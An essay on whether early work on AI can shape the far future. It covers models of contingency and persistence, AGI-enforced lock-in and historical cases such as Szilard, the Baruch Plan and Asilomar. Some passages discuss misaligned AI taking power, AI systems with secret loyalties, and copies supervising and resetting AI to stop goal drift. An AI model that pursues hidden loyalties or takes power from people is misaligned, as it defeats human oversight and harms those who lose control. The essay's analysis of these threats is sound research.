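Even if how well the future goes depends mainly on how AI turns out, people working on AI now may not be able to change the outcome. Garfinkel gives the example of an Englishman in 1780 who foresees that industry will transform the world and wants to help it go well, in a way that still benefits people today. He has picked the right technology at about the right time, but it is not at all clear that he could have achieved much. Garfinkel thinks the same of the people who first worked on the wheel, steel, the steam engine and electricity.

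He concludes that long-term importance is at most necessary for leverage, and a flawed guide to it. The Englishman could have failed in several ways. Perhaps so many people were building machines that industry would have developed in much the same way without him. Perhaps he could have changed it, but later generations would have undone his work. Or he might have changed the world permanently but had no way of knowing in 1780 whether the change would be good. Anyone who applies the example to AI should say which of these failures they expect, because evidence against one may not count against the others. The example also relies only on what we can imagine, and the record of people who actually tried to steer new technologies is better evidence.

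Garfinkel then looked for reasons AI might be an exception. Competition over AI could lead to a war between great powers, but hardly anyone had researched how likely this was, and even a mid-sized war might not affect the very long run (a view he admitted was somewhat callous). An accident with a very capable system could derail civilisation, but most of the published arguments were about a single system that suddenly outstripped all others and was then given a simple goal. Machine-learning researchers, however, tend to choose the goal or the feedback first and then use it to make the system more capable.

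An early decision about AI might also become locked in, but Garfinkel thought that history gave little support for this. A few choices about the major religions have lasted for thousands of years, but few others have lasted even hundreds. It is also hard to guess what anyone should want to fix in place while everything around it changes.

Despite all this, he was fairly optimistic about AI safety and governance. He knew of no cause that was highly assured of having a long-term effect, and these fields at least offered plausible routes to one. But he warned of "justification drift", in which a community stays interested in AI while its reasons keep changing. Since 2018, longtermists have worked out the lock-in argument in much more detail, and they now rely on it a good deal. Relying on it is fine if the argument is sound, but is also a reason to check it carefully.

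### Significance, persistence and contingency

MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, offer a way to put Garfinkel's objection into numbers. They consider some feature of the world, which could be as large as the existence of human civilisation or as small as the QWERTY keyboard, and an event that affects it, such as a decision to fund a project. V is the total value that the feature contributes and T is how long it lasts, given the event. ΔV and ΔT are the differences that the event makes to V and T, compared with what would have happened otherwise. Then:

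Significance = ΔV / ΔT

Persistence = T

Contingency = ΔT / T

ΔV = significance × persistence × contingency

The last line is true by definition, since the durations cancel. The framework is useful because people can often make a rough estimate of each factor when they have no idea how to estimate the product.

Suppose an industrial economy is worth 10 points a year and lasts 1,000 years, and early work adds ten of those years. Its contingency is 10/1000, or 0.01, so the gain is 10 × 1000 × 0.01 = 100 points. A less important feature, such as a legal tradition, might be worth only 1 point a year but also last 1,000 years and exist only because of the work. Its contingency is then 1, and the gain is 1 × 1000 × 1 = 1,000 points. This is ten times the gain from industry, so an Englishman who chose to work on industry because it mattered most would have achieved less than he could have.

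But the example depends on a contingency of 1, which is extraordinary. Suppose the legal tradition has a 50% chance of arising without the work and a 51% chance with it. MacAskill and colleagues handle uncertainty by using expected values and expected durations in the same formulas. The expected duration rises from 500 years to 510, so contingency is 10/510, or about 0.02, and the gain is 10 points. The industrial work is then ten times better. Garfinkel's objection is therefore a reason to estimate contingency before choosing a cause, not a reason to prefer minor causes. Contingency is harder to estimate than importance because it requires a view about what would have happened otherwise.

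The gain also depends on which years the work adds. MacAskill and colleagues give the example of a feature worth 1, 2, 4 and 8 in four successive periods. Without the event, the feature is present only in the middle two periods. With the event, it is present in all four, so the event adds 1 and 8, a gain of 9. Persistence is 4 and contingency is one half. Significance is 4.5, the average value of the added periods, which is higher than the feature's overall average with the event (3.75) or without it (3).

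The formulas fit less well when work improves something that would exist anyway, which is how most people think of AI safety. Suppose that an AI-based civilisation will last a million years whatever anyone does, but early work raises its value from 5 points a year to 6, a gain of a million points. The duration has not changed, so contingency is 0 and calculating significance would mean dividing by zero. MacAskill and colleagues say that their definitions make most intuitive sense when an event mainly adds time. They also sketch an alternative in which significance is V/T and contingency is ΔV/V. Here, that gives 6 × 1,000,000 × 1/6, which correctly equals a million points.

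Another solution is to choose a narrower feature, such as "an AI-based civilisation with good institutions". This choice matters because the usual form of the objection depends on choosing a broader one. Someone who asks only whether AI will exist will find contingency close to zero, because many companies and governments are trying to build it, and may wrongly conclude that there is nothing to do.

 

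### How chance events wear an effect away

In these examples the duration is given. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Christian Tarsney asks what happens when unpredictable events can wipe out a difference that someone has made. He considers a person who tries to put the world into a better state instead of a worse one. He also requires, in addition to the conditions in the leverage formula, that the worse state would have lasted. If a dictatorship would have fallen within twenty years anyway, preventing it gains at most twenty years, however stable the democracy that takes its place.

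Tarsney imagines events that put the world into one state or the other regardless of what anyone did earlier. A war might destroy the civilisation that someone worked to save, or a new civilisation might arise where an old one had died out. If such events happen at a constant rate r per year, the chance that an effect lasts t years is e^(−rt), and it lasts 1/r years on average. At 1% a year, an effect lasts 100 years on average and has less than a 1% chance of lasting 500.

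This can change the ranking of options. At a rate of 1% a year, the legal tradition that exists only because of the work yields about 100 points, not the 1,000 it seemed to yield. The ten extra years of industry still yield about 95 if they come straight away.

Tarsney uses the model to compare two ways of spending $1 million. Spending it on public health in poor countries buys about 10,000 quality-adjusted life years, each equivalent to one year of life in full health. Spending it on reducing existential risk slightly raises the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years. To estimate the increase, he supposes that all human labour over that period could raise the chance by one percentage point. A million dollars pays for about 20,000 of the 10^16 hours of that labour, so it raises the chance by 2 × 10^−14. He calls this figure almost certainly far too pessimistic. He also counts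 only the value that arises after the thousand years.

If humanity stays on Earth and remains about as well off as today, the expected gain is roughly:

Gain = p × v / r

Here p is the change in probability and v is the value of civilisation per year, which Tarsney puts at six billion quality-adjusted life years. The spending on existential risk beats public health only if r is below about 1.2 in 100 million a year, or one nullifying event every 83 million years. This condition is very demanding, because Tarsney thinks the evolution of another intelligent species on Earth might alone push r above the limit. If people settle other stars at a tenth of the speed of light, the value at stake grows roughly with the cube of time, and the limit rises to about one event every 7,400 years.

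Less pessimistic inputs make the limit 500,000 times higher. If $1 million buys a one-in-ten-billion reduction in risk, and the future Earth supports a hundred times as much value as today's, the limit is 0.6% a year, or one event every 170 years, even if nobody ever leaves the solar system. So people can't decide whether to be longtermists from the model alone. They also need to estimate r and how much their money or labour achieves.

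Uncertainty about r strengthens the longtermist case. Suppose r is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01% a year. The expected duration is 100 years at the first rate and 10,000 at the second, which averages 5,050. Averaging the two rates first would give only 198 years. A modest chance that the world is very stable can therefore account for nearly all of the expected value. Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism looks robust for people who simply maximise expected value, but that on some plausible views of the world it depends on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs. Many people refuse to base their decisions on such small probabilities.

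Tarsney also distinguishes two reasons why someone might be unable to improve the far future. Either nothing they could do would have a large and lasting effect, or some available action would but nobody can identify it. He finds the second much more plausible. A person who knew the chances of every consequence of every action could write instructions for the world's key people and institutions, and include enough new theorems and correct predictions to convince them to follow those instructions. If he is right, the Englishman in 1780 mainly lacked information, and research into which features of a society persist could be more useful than an early attempt to change one of them.

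### How AI could make an effect last

The rate of nullifying events could change over time. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the most detailed argument that AI could bring this rate close to zero for some features of society. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

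The paper begins with the reasons governments have not lasted. Foreign powers conquer them, leaders die and their successors want something different, new technologies favour new values, and soldiers or citizens rebel. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years. Finnveden and his co-authors argue in three steps that an institution run by AGI could avoid all of these threats.

1. It preserves its goals exactly. Written constitutions leave out most of what their founders thought, but an institution could store an entire artificial mind that had learned the founders' views in detail, and start up a fresh copy to judge each new case. Keeping several copies protects against damage. If each of five copies has an independent 1% chance of developing a particular error, most of them will share it only about once in 100,000 times.
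2. It stays loyal to those goals. AI systems that share them do all the essential work, so the institution no longer depends on human soldiers or officials. Systems that learn about the world might gradually change their goals, but the institution could reset them often, have less exposed copies supervise them, and take majority votes.
3. It protects itself. It keeps copies of everything it needs all over the world, so that only a global disaster or a deliberate attack could destroy it, and it watches for anyone building weapons of mass destruction or a rival power.

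They think such an institution could last for millions of years, and plausibly trillions, unless it met a powerful alien civilisation. They consider the arguments about storage and self-protection solid, but are less sure about loyalty because they cannot identify and rule out every way an AI system's goals might drift.

The argument has demanding assumptions. Somebody must first work out how to give AGI the intended goals, though only for systems of about human ability. The methods could be slow and expensive, because the institution could ban less careful competitors. The institution must also begin with uncontested military and economic dominance. If nobody works out how to give AGI the intended goals, Finnveden and his co-authors expect misaligned AI to end up in charge, which would be a different kind of lock-in.

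Even if every step is correct, the argument mainly shows that an institution's goals could persist. The paper claims that this is feasible, not that it is likely, and acknowledges that the future may not depend much on what people do now. Perhaps almost nobody would choose to build an institution whose goals they could never revise. Perhaps most people would reach similar views about what is good if they thought for long enough, in which case it would matter much less who built it.

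One reason to expect lock-in eventually is that if society has some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will almost certainly enter one given enough time. This is true, but it gives little reason to expect lock-in within the lifetimes of people alive now. At 0.1% a year, the chance is 63% over a thousand years but less than 10% over the next century.

### MacAskill's other mechanisms

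In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill argues that much of this could happen soon. He wrote the essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. To refute the view that only preventing extinction has lasting effects, he looks for events that could easily go otherwise, would have effects for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and should change our estimate of how good the far future will be.

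Societies have always been in flux, which seems to count against MacAskill's view that they could settle into a lasting state. He replies that a roulette wheel is unpredictable while it spins, but the ball still settles into one slot. The analogy shows that past flux doesn't prove there will be future flux, but it doesn't establish that society is like a roulette wheel, so the case depends on the particular mechanisms that might make society settle.

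MacAskill's overall estimate is that the variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, in expectation, and that most of the fall will come from something other than human extinction or AI taking power from people. On the variance measure used to judge dominance, learning how this century turned out would therefore explain about a third of the difference between possible futures. The standard deviation would fall by only 18%. The estimate is his personal judgment, not the result of a model. It also does not measure anyone's leverage, since events could settle a third of the variance without anybody being able to foresee or alter them.

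The estimate also depends on AGI arriving fairly soon. MacAskill cites forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus that put the chance of AGI by 2045 at 77%. He puts the chance that an intelligence explosion begins within ten years at over one in three in *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of the essay published by Forethought.

**Immortality.** Death has always limited how long one person's values can dominate a state. MacAskill asks what would have happened if Stalin could have uploaded his mind in the 1950s and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. But ageing may matter less than this suggests. Finnveden et al. report an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that, without ageing, the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. They also cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks succession was by far the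 biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. Both could be right, because rivals remove most dictators long before old age does, but the few very secure regimes change when the leader dies. In MacAskill's example, the copies matter more than the long life because they would also remove Stalin's rivals.

**Designed minds and self-modification.** If most future minds are AI systems, whoever designs them will be able to choose their preferences. A dictator could then create citizens who could never want to rebel, and would have no need to spy on them. MacAskill thinks that designing minds could also fix a society's values without any dictator. Moral progress may depend on new generations who do not fully inherit their parents' views, and a society that designed its successors to agree with it would lose that source of change. People might also modify themselves.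 A zealot, for example, might choose to become unable to doubt his religion, though this matters for the long run only if such people hold power for a very long time. We have some grounds today for thinking that fixing values would be a mistake, because few of us would be glad if the people of 1780 had fixed their moral views forever, and we have no special reason to trust our own.

**Technological maturity.** Once people have discovered nearly everything there is to discover, new inventions will no longer upset the existing order. This argument assumes that important discoveries will run out. It also doesn't apply to the period before then, when an intelligence explosion would bring new technologies faster than ever and r might be unusually high.

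**Concentration of power.** Rapid progress could turn a small lead into a decisive one, leaving a single country or group in control. MacAskill thinks that the people most likely to become global dictators are more likely than average to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic, and that a dictator would never have to answer opposing arguments. Of his mechanisms, this is the one where people today can most confidently say which result is worse. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post on LessWrong, lists audits to find AI systems with secret loyalties and better security for model training as ways to address it. The post describes the threat as newly formulated, with little empirical work behind it.

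**Space settlement.** If a star system is much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever gets it first could keep it indefinitely. Star systems might initially go to whoever reaches them first, or to the highest bidder in an auction, and either would turn a temporary advantage into a permanent one. MacAskill thinks this could happen surprisingly soon after an intelligence explosion, because launching small probes to every star system in the galaxy would take only minutes or hours of the Sun's energy output. Nobody knows whether defence would be so easy against technologies that do not exist yet. Access to orbit raises a nearer-term version of the same worry. In an interview published by Forethought, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity, whether it could use that lead to shut rivals out of space, and how those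 rivals might fight back.

None of these mechanisms has to work perfectly at the start. A government that can secure its power for ten years might use that time to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Ten such terms would last over 10,000 years, and a regime with a 90% chance of getting through each one would have a 35% chance of getting through them all. This assumes that each term would be as safe as the last despite being twice as long, which is doubtful. Nazi Germany, which was meant to last a thousand years, got through its first ten but fell about two years later.

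MacAskill also suggests that the American founders may already have succeeded in shaping the very long run. The liberal values in their Constitution have survived in recognisable form, and if the United States leads in superintelligence and builds AI-enforced institutions on those values, the founders will have steered the future in a direction they would have liked. This offers a reply to Garfinkel, since they wrote the Constitution only seven years after his Englishman was wondering what to do about industry. But the example fits poorly with the case for working on the dominant technology, because the founders were working on government.

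### Rivals and resistance

Many of these arguments assume that somebody wins. A reader of MacAskill's summary asked what would happen if several undying institutions with conflicting values had to compete. The ones that spread fastest might gradually replace the others, and the future would be no more settled than the course of evolution. Finnveden and his co-authors partly answer this by arguing that if anyone can give capable AI any goal, an institution's values will have much less effect on how well it competes, so competition will not favour particular values. This is plausible, but it requires every serious competitor to be able to give its AI the goals it chooses. MacAskill thinks two countries could also build AI systems to enforce a treaty between them, provided each could verify what the other's systems were designed to do.

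A different criticism is that people will resist losing control to AI. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, examines two scenarios in which humans gradually lose that control. He objects that the scenarios include feedback that increases the danger but none that limits it, as if societies would offer no meaningful opposition. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. He expects people to interpret what is happening, organise and resist, so the course of AI may branch or even reverse.

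Part of Jedlička's criticism applies to MacAskill and to *AGI and Lock-in*, though he is not writing about either. Anyone who expects to lose all influence permanently has a strong reason to fight before it happens. Jedlička uses historical analogies only to illustrate recurring patterns, so we can't estimate from them how often resistance would succeed. If he is right, the effect on the argument for early work is mixed. More conflict leaves more of the outcome open, which raises contingency, but it also makes any particular result less likely to last and harder to foresee.

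Together, these arguments make a much stronger case for lasting effects from AI than from steam or electricity, because an AI system might enforce its designer's intentions after the designer's death, which an engine could not do. The arguments give less support to the claim that one more worker can change which effects last, and that worker would still have to know which effects would be good.

### Knowing which result is better

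MacAskill argues that the longtermist case for preventing human extinction needs more than the belief that a future with civilisation is better than one without, because other civilisations might replace ours. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. Even if none did, he gives about a 50% chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe. If those civilisations were as good as ours in expectation, preventing human extinction would be worth perhaps 75% less than if nothing replaced us. Someone who wants to avoid that reduction has to argue that the replacements would be worse.

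The same is true of a takeover by AI, which would probably leave a growing civilisation of machines. Calling that a long-run disaster means judging that the machines' civilisation would be worse than a human one. MacAskill sees no strong reason to allow that judgment while refusing to compare, say, a future under American dominance with one under Chinese dominance. He has a point, but a person can accept both kinds of comparison and still be much surer of one than of the other. In the leverage formula, someone who is 95% sure that a global dictatorship would be worse than the alternative has a direction factor of 0.9, while someone who is 55% sure which country's dominance would be better has a factor of 0.1. If everything else is equal, the work against dictatorship has nine times the leverage.

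Keeping the future open is one way to need less foresight. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest that a good institution might resist all change except from a few sources that people endorse, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. That partly answers Garfinkel's worry about fixing something in place while the world changes, because later generations, who will know more, could correct earlier mistakes. But an open future can be lost at any time, and stopping one group from seizing permanent control in 2035 achieves little if another does it in 2045. Keeping the future open for long would require durable institutions, and someone would have to decide now which kinds of change those institutions should allow.

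## What early attempts to steer new technologies achieved

In 1933, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard was in much the same position as Garfinkel's imaginary Englishman of 1780. He had recently fled to England from the Nazis. He saw that if a neutron could make an atom give off two more neutrons, those two could break up further atoms, starting a chain reaction that would release enormous energy. He then spent years trying to control what came of the idea.

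People who ask whether early work on a dangerous technology can succeed usually cite Szilard, the American plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, or a 1975 conference on genetic engineering. In each case, it is useful to ask what people foresaw, what they did, what changed, how long the change lasted, and what would probably have happened anyway. The last question is the hardest to answer, but we can't tell whether they achieved anything without answering it.

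### Szilard and the chain reaction

*Scientists with a secret*, by the historian Spencer Weart (1976), reconstructs Szilard's campaign from the physicists' papers and from interviews. Szilard warned the British government of a small but real chance of bombs thousands of times more powerful than ordinary ones. He patented the chain reaction in 1934 and persuaded the government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other.

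Leading British physicists were unenthusiastic about Szilard's efforts. They suspected that he wanted to make money from the patent, and they thought, correctly, that the mechanisms he had in mind would not work. He had foreseen the danger but did not know which element would produce it until January 1939, when he heard that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them.

At Columbia University, Leo Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist there, to keep work on fission secret. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that both of them wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down a remote possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

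By mid-March, groups in New York and Paris had both found that fission releases neutrons, which a chain reaction needs. The Paris group, under Frédéric Joliot, published at once. Nobody had yet published how many neutrons each fission releases, and Szilard and his friends tried to keep that number secret. They came surprisingly close to succeeding. Fermi disliked the idea but went along with the majority and delayed his papers. A group in Washington promised to hold back its results. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan, as did the editor of the journal that printed nearly all important American physics.

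Joliot refused to withhold publication. Szilard had written to him in February that a cable might follow, and when none came for weeks, the French assumed he had dropped the idea. When the cable came, it was from refugees with little standing, and the French might have taken it more seriously from Fermi. They also thought a bomb was many years away, feared losing credit and funding to rivals who published, and had seen a false news report that Americans had already announced their result. On 22 April they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research began in both countries.

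Szilard had more success in 1940. He withheld his own paper on reactors and persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back one that suggested a route to plutonium, the explosive in the Nagasaki bomb. That June the physicist Gregory Breit, who had discussed secrecy at length with Szilard, used his seat on a National Research Council committee to ask journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. Within weeks American physicists were censoring their whole field, without any government involvement. The main difference from 1939 was that German troops were overrunning France. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit he would have opposed the plan six months earlier.

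### Whether the graphite secret mattered

People who credit Szilard with slowing the German bomb usually point to graphite. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The main candidates were graphite and heavy water, which was extremely scarce. In spring 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that the carbon in graphite absorbs very few neutrons. When Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure, Fermi lost his temper, but a senior colleague eventually persuaded him to keep it secret. In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured a much higher absorption, and his colleagues later gave up on graphite. Weart thought that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

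Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, used the German reports and modern data to recalculate Bothe's results. They found that his graphite really was unsuitable. It contained about seven parts per million of boron, which absorbs neutrons over 200,000 times more readily than carbon does. They put the graphite's absorption at 7.7 millibarns (a measure of how likely an atom is to capture a neutron), compared with 3.2 for pure carbon and 4.1 for the best American graphite. One of Bothe's colleagues had calculated that neutrons could not multiply at all above 7.8 millibarns.

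The Americans had almost the same difficulty but overcame it, largely because a Pennsylvania company had unusually pure petroleum coke, the raw material for graphite. In Germany, Wilhelm Hanle detected the boron within months of Bothe's experiment, but the army concluded in February 1942 that making purer carbon was practically impossible. Coke was also very scarce because steelmakers needed it.

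If Park and colleagues are right, Fermi's secret measurement would probably have been of little use to the Germans, because Heisenberg had already predicted the value. Publishing it would have drawn attention to impurities sooner and might have prompted a search for better graphite in 1940, but the Germans would still have lacked the coke needed to make it.

Katja Grace had reached a similar judgment earlier, in a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI risk. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), she concluded that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but that this may have made little difference because Germany fell far behind for unrelated reasons. She also doubts that the warning Szilard and Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in 1939 mattered much. It led to a government committee, but the committee does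 not appear to have caused American work to accelerate later. MIRI cautions that nobody separately vetted these conclusions. Weart's history supports her conclusion about the committee, which he describes as all but inactive.

The United States kept the basic science of the atomic bomb secret for about five years. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how the government published an official account of the bomb project days after Hiroshima. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project and was obsessed with security, supported publication because he thought the account would be of little use to the Soviet Union, but the Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies in Russian.

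Unlike Garfinkel's Englishman, Szilard knew roughly what was coming and had good reason to think that a Nazi bomb would be a disaster, but he lacked authority. Langosco (2022), in *Linkpost*, reviews a report by Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis, who argue that Szilard and other scientists failed to influence the big decisions about the bomb because they were not the people making them. Langosco accepts a weaker lesson, that anyone who wants influence needs to understand the institutions involved. The events of 1940 fit this lesson better, since Breit couldn't compel anybody but knew which committee to use.

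### The Baruch Plan

Several people foresaw the nuclear arms race before anyone had a bomb. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr warned Churchill and Roosevelt about it in 1944, but Roosevelt mainly came away thinking that Bohr might be a security risk. That September two senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, wrote that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test. Most officials were less perceptive. General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, compared Soviet industry to an ox-cart and American industry to a car.

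The most detailed proposal came in March 1946 from a group of consultants that included Robert Oppenheimer. An international authority would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous nuclear plant. It would spread the plants across countries so that no state would gain a decisive lead if the system broke down. The United States would hand over its bombs in the final stage. Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan to the United Nations in June, made it harsher. He wanted violators punished swiftly, with no Security Council veto, and a survey of Soviet resources before the United States gave up anything comparable.

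The Soviet Union replied with a plan to ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months. In December ten members of the UN commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in effect ended it.

The Baruch Plan did nothing to stop the arms race. There were fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959. According to a 2026 forum post, *you need to know about the baruch plan*, diplomats haggled until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, the UN commission ended in 1952, and a much weaker body, the International Atomic Energy Agency, followed in 1957. American scientists won a smaller victory at home. They had put more effort into keeping atomic energy out of military hands than into studying the international plans, and in August 1946 Congress gave control to a civilian commission.

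Zaidi and Dafoe call the plan's failure overdetermined, meaning that it had more than enough causes. Stalin was committed to building a bomb and did not seem to fear an arms race. Many American officials expected to stay ahead for years. Any inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have looked like a threat to the Soviet Union's survival. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that clearer policymaking would have changed the result, and can imagine success only in very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or equal military power on both sides. In the leverage formula, V was enormous for an adviser in 1946, but Δp was close to zero.

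It is also debatable how serious this attempt was. The introduction to *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the House Foreign Affairs Committee, calls it early and serious. Zaidi and Dafoe agree that the March proposal was sincere, but say that by mid-1946 the American government had given up hope and was negotiating for propaganda. If so, the failure of the talks is weaker evidence than it seems of what sincere negotiators could have achieved. People who agreed about the danger also disagreed sharply about the remedy. Bertrand Russell, whose forecast of nuclear catastrophe later failed, wanted the United States to threaten war.

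### Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, and some began to worry about their own experiments. Paul Berg of Stanford had planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut, but he postponed the experiment after other scientists objected. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues publicly asked researchers everywhere to suspend certain kinds of work, and as far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

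About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume under safeguards that matched the risk, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that would die outside them. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research in the United States, made similar rules a condition of its grants.

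The pause lasted seven months. The NIH relaxed the strictest rules within a few years, as experience suggested that most of the experiments were harmless. Local committees still review such work today. No known epidemic has come from it, either because the precautions worked or because there was never much danger. Since nothing went wrong after the NIH relaxed the rules, the second explanation seems more likely for most ordinary experiments.

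Some regulation would probably have come without the conference. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, suspended some of the riskier research at Harvard and MIT, and Congress soon considered several bills. The scientists' main achievement may have been writing the rules themselves, in a form that let research continue.

In *The Asilomar Conference*, Grace (2015) compares the episode with present preparations for AI and separates worries about laboratory accidents from social and military ones. This distinction matters because the organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda. The Soviet Union was then secretly setting up a large weapons programme that would use the new genetics, and the biologists' agreement in California did not restrain it.

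One lasting effect of the 1975 Asilomar meeting was probably unintended. According to *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment*, by an organiser of a later Asilomar meeting, much of the thinking that came out of the 1975 meeting equated safety with physical containment. That approach doesn't suit crops or bacteria engineered for release.

### Railway gauge and the typewriter keyboard

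Nobody who chose a railway gauge or a keyboard was trying to improve the far future, but both are standard examples of path dependence.

George Stephenson built early English railways with the rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart, close to the width he knew from colliery wagonways. His biographer Samuel Smiles reports that he urged the builders of separate lines to use the same width, because the lines would one day meet. Isambard Kingdom Brunel thought he could do better and gave the Great Western Railway a gauge of about seven feet. A royal commission ran trials in 1845, and Brunel's trains were faster. The commissioners still recommended Stephenson's gauge, largely because Britain already had about seven times as much track in it as in Brunel's. Parliament required it for most new lines in 1846, and more than half of the world's track uses it today.

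In the terms of MacAskill and colleagues, this choice has high persistence, because it has lasted almost two centuries, and high contingency, because it could have gone otherwise, but its significance is modest. French and Japanese trains now run at 300 kilometres an hour on Stephenson's gauge, so the narrower track was less of a handicap than Brunel supposed. The choice was also reversible. In 1886 railways in the American South moved one rail on more than 11,000 miles of track in about two days, so that trains could run through to the rest of the country. Stephenson correctly foresaw that a common width would be useful, and he could know that without knowing the best width.

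The keyboard is more controversial. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, David (1985) argued that the market had settled on an inferior layout. Typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout. *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence*, a set of online notes, defends the general logic that people keep using an old technology because switching costs too much, even though another might have served everyone better. Suppose a better layout would save each typist $50 a year for twenty years if every office had it, and that learning it costs $300. Everyone would gain if they all switched together, but a typist who switched alone would lose her $300 because offices would still have only QWERTY machines.

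Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, replied that the QWERTY layout was not inferior. They reviewed typing experiments and ergonomic studies and found virtually no evidence that its main rival, which August Dvorak patented in 1936, was better. The best-known result in favour of the Dvorak layout came from a 1944 US Navy study, and they suspected that Dvorak was involved in it. Reason magazine's *Typing Errors* (1996) distinguishes the claim that the past influences the future, which hardly anyone denies, from the claim that people are stuck with choices that no longer make sense, which is much harder to show.

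Some experimental evidence supports the sceptics. *Battle of the Keys* (2021) reports that in 2009 Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan tested how often people in a laboratory market would stay with an inferior product, and found no examples. This is suggestive, though people in an experiment do not have to give up years of training when they switch.

*Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (2011) concludes that the QWERTY layout was about as good a solution as its designers could expect to find in 1873, with their resources, to a serious but temporary problem. The problem was that the typebars of early machines jammed easily. Touch typing became common only later, so the designers had no way to choose a layout that suited it. This is a small instance of the dilemma of control, in which a technology is easiest to change when people know least about its effects.

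A well-meaning person in 1873 could not have done much good by working on keyboards, whoever is right about typing speeds. If David is right, an early choice lasted, but nobody could have known which choice was better. If Liebowitz and Margolis are right, the choice made little difference.

### What a handful of cases can show

Very few deliberate attempts are on record. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* found only six cases of private actors restraining a technology that seemed somewhat similar to AI development, and two of those are Szilard's campaign and Asilomar. Several reports that draw the same lesson may therefore be relying on the same two events. Such a small sample is also weak evidence. Even if early attempts succeeded half the time, three in a row would all fail one time in eight.

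The cases are also famous, and that distorts the record. Suppose five of 100 early attempts succeed, and later writers describe every success but only one failure in ten. The record then holds five successes and nine or ten failures, so the success rate looks like about one in three instead of one in twenty. The bias can also run the other way, since a danger that somebody quietly removes may go unrecorded.

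The main difficulty in judging these attempts is that there is no control group, since we can't rerun 1939 without Szilard. Historians can still test one causal link at a time, as Park and colleagues did with graphite, and this is much more informative than asking whether the whole story ended well. Zaidi and Dafoe give similar advice. They count their entire episode as a single observation, so they study how decision-makers formed beliefs and reacted to information instead of treating the final vote as the main evidence. AI Impacts, a research group that collects early efforts against new risks, asks how closely each one resembles the situation of interest, whether it worked and how it failed.

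Ord (2022) considers the atomic bomb a very useful case for people developing AI, because scientists in many countries knew in advance that it might have tremendous implications. But Zaidi and Dafoe point out that governments controlled early nuclear technology, while private companies develop most AI and already make money from it. A country that can reliably strike back gains little from more nuclear weapons, whereas there is no obvious point beyond which further advances in AI bring little gain. Most of the differences they list suggest that AI will be harder to control, though they thought that the great powers of 2021 knew each other better than those of 1946 did.

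### Features to look for in a new case

These cases still offer some guidance. The table counts a feature as well supported if at least two cases suggest that it helps and no case clearly counts against it. All the well-supported features concern whether people can agree to hold back for a few months or years. There is much less evidence about what makes a good result last, which the longtermist argument depends on.

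| Feature | Evidence | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Few people have to agree | Breit needed only the physicists and their editors, and Asilomar involved a small field. With few parties, one refusal can still be fatal, as Joliot's was. | Well supported |
| Somebody controls a bottleneck | Journal editors could stop papers in 1940, and the NIH could withhold grants in 1976. | Well supported |
| Those who must act agree on the danger | Physicists accepted censorship once France was falling, and biologists paused their own work. Joliot in 1939 and Stalin in 1946 did not share the fear. | Well supported |
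| Holding back does not weaken anyone's position | Joliot feared losing credit and funding, and both superpowers feared for their security. Biologists everywhere paused together. | Well supported |
| The government may step in if nobody else acts | Center on Long-Term Risk lists this as a factor, and it fits Asilomar. In 1940 physicists acted although the government had left the matter to them. | Weakly supported |
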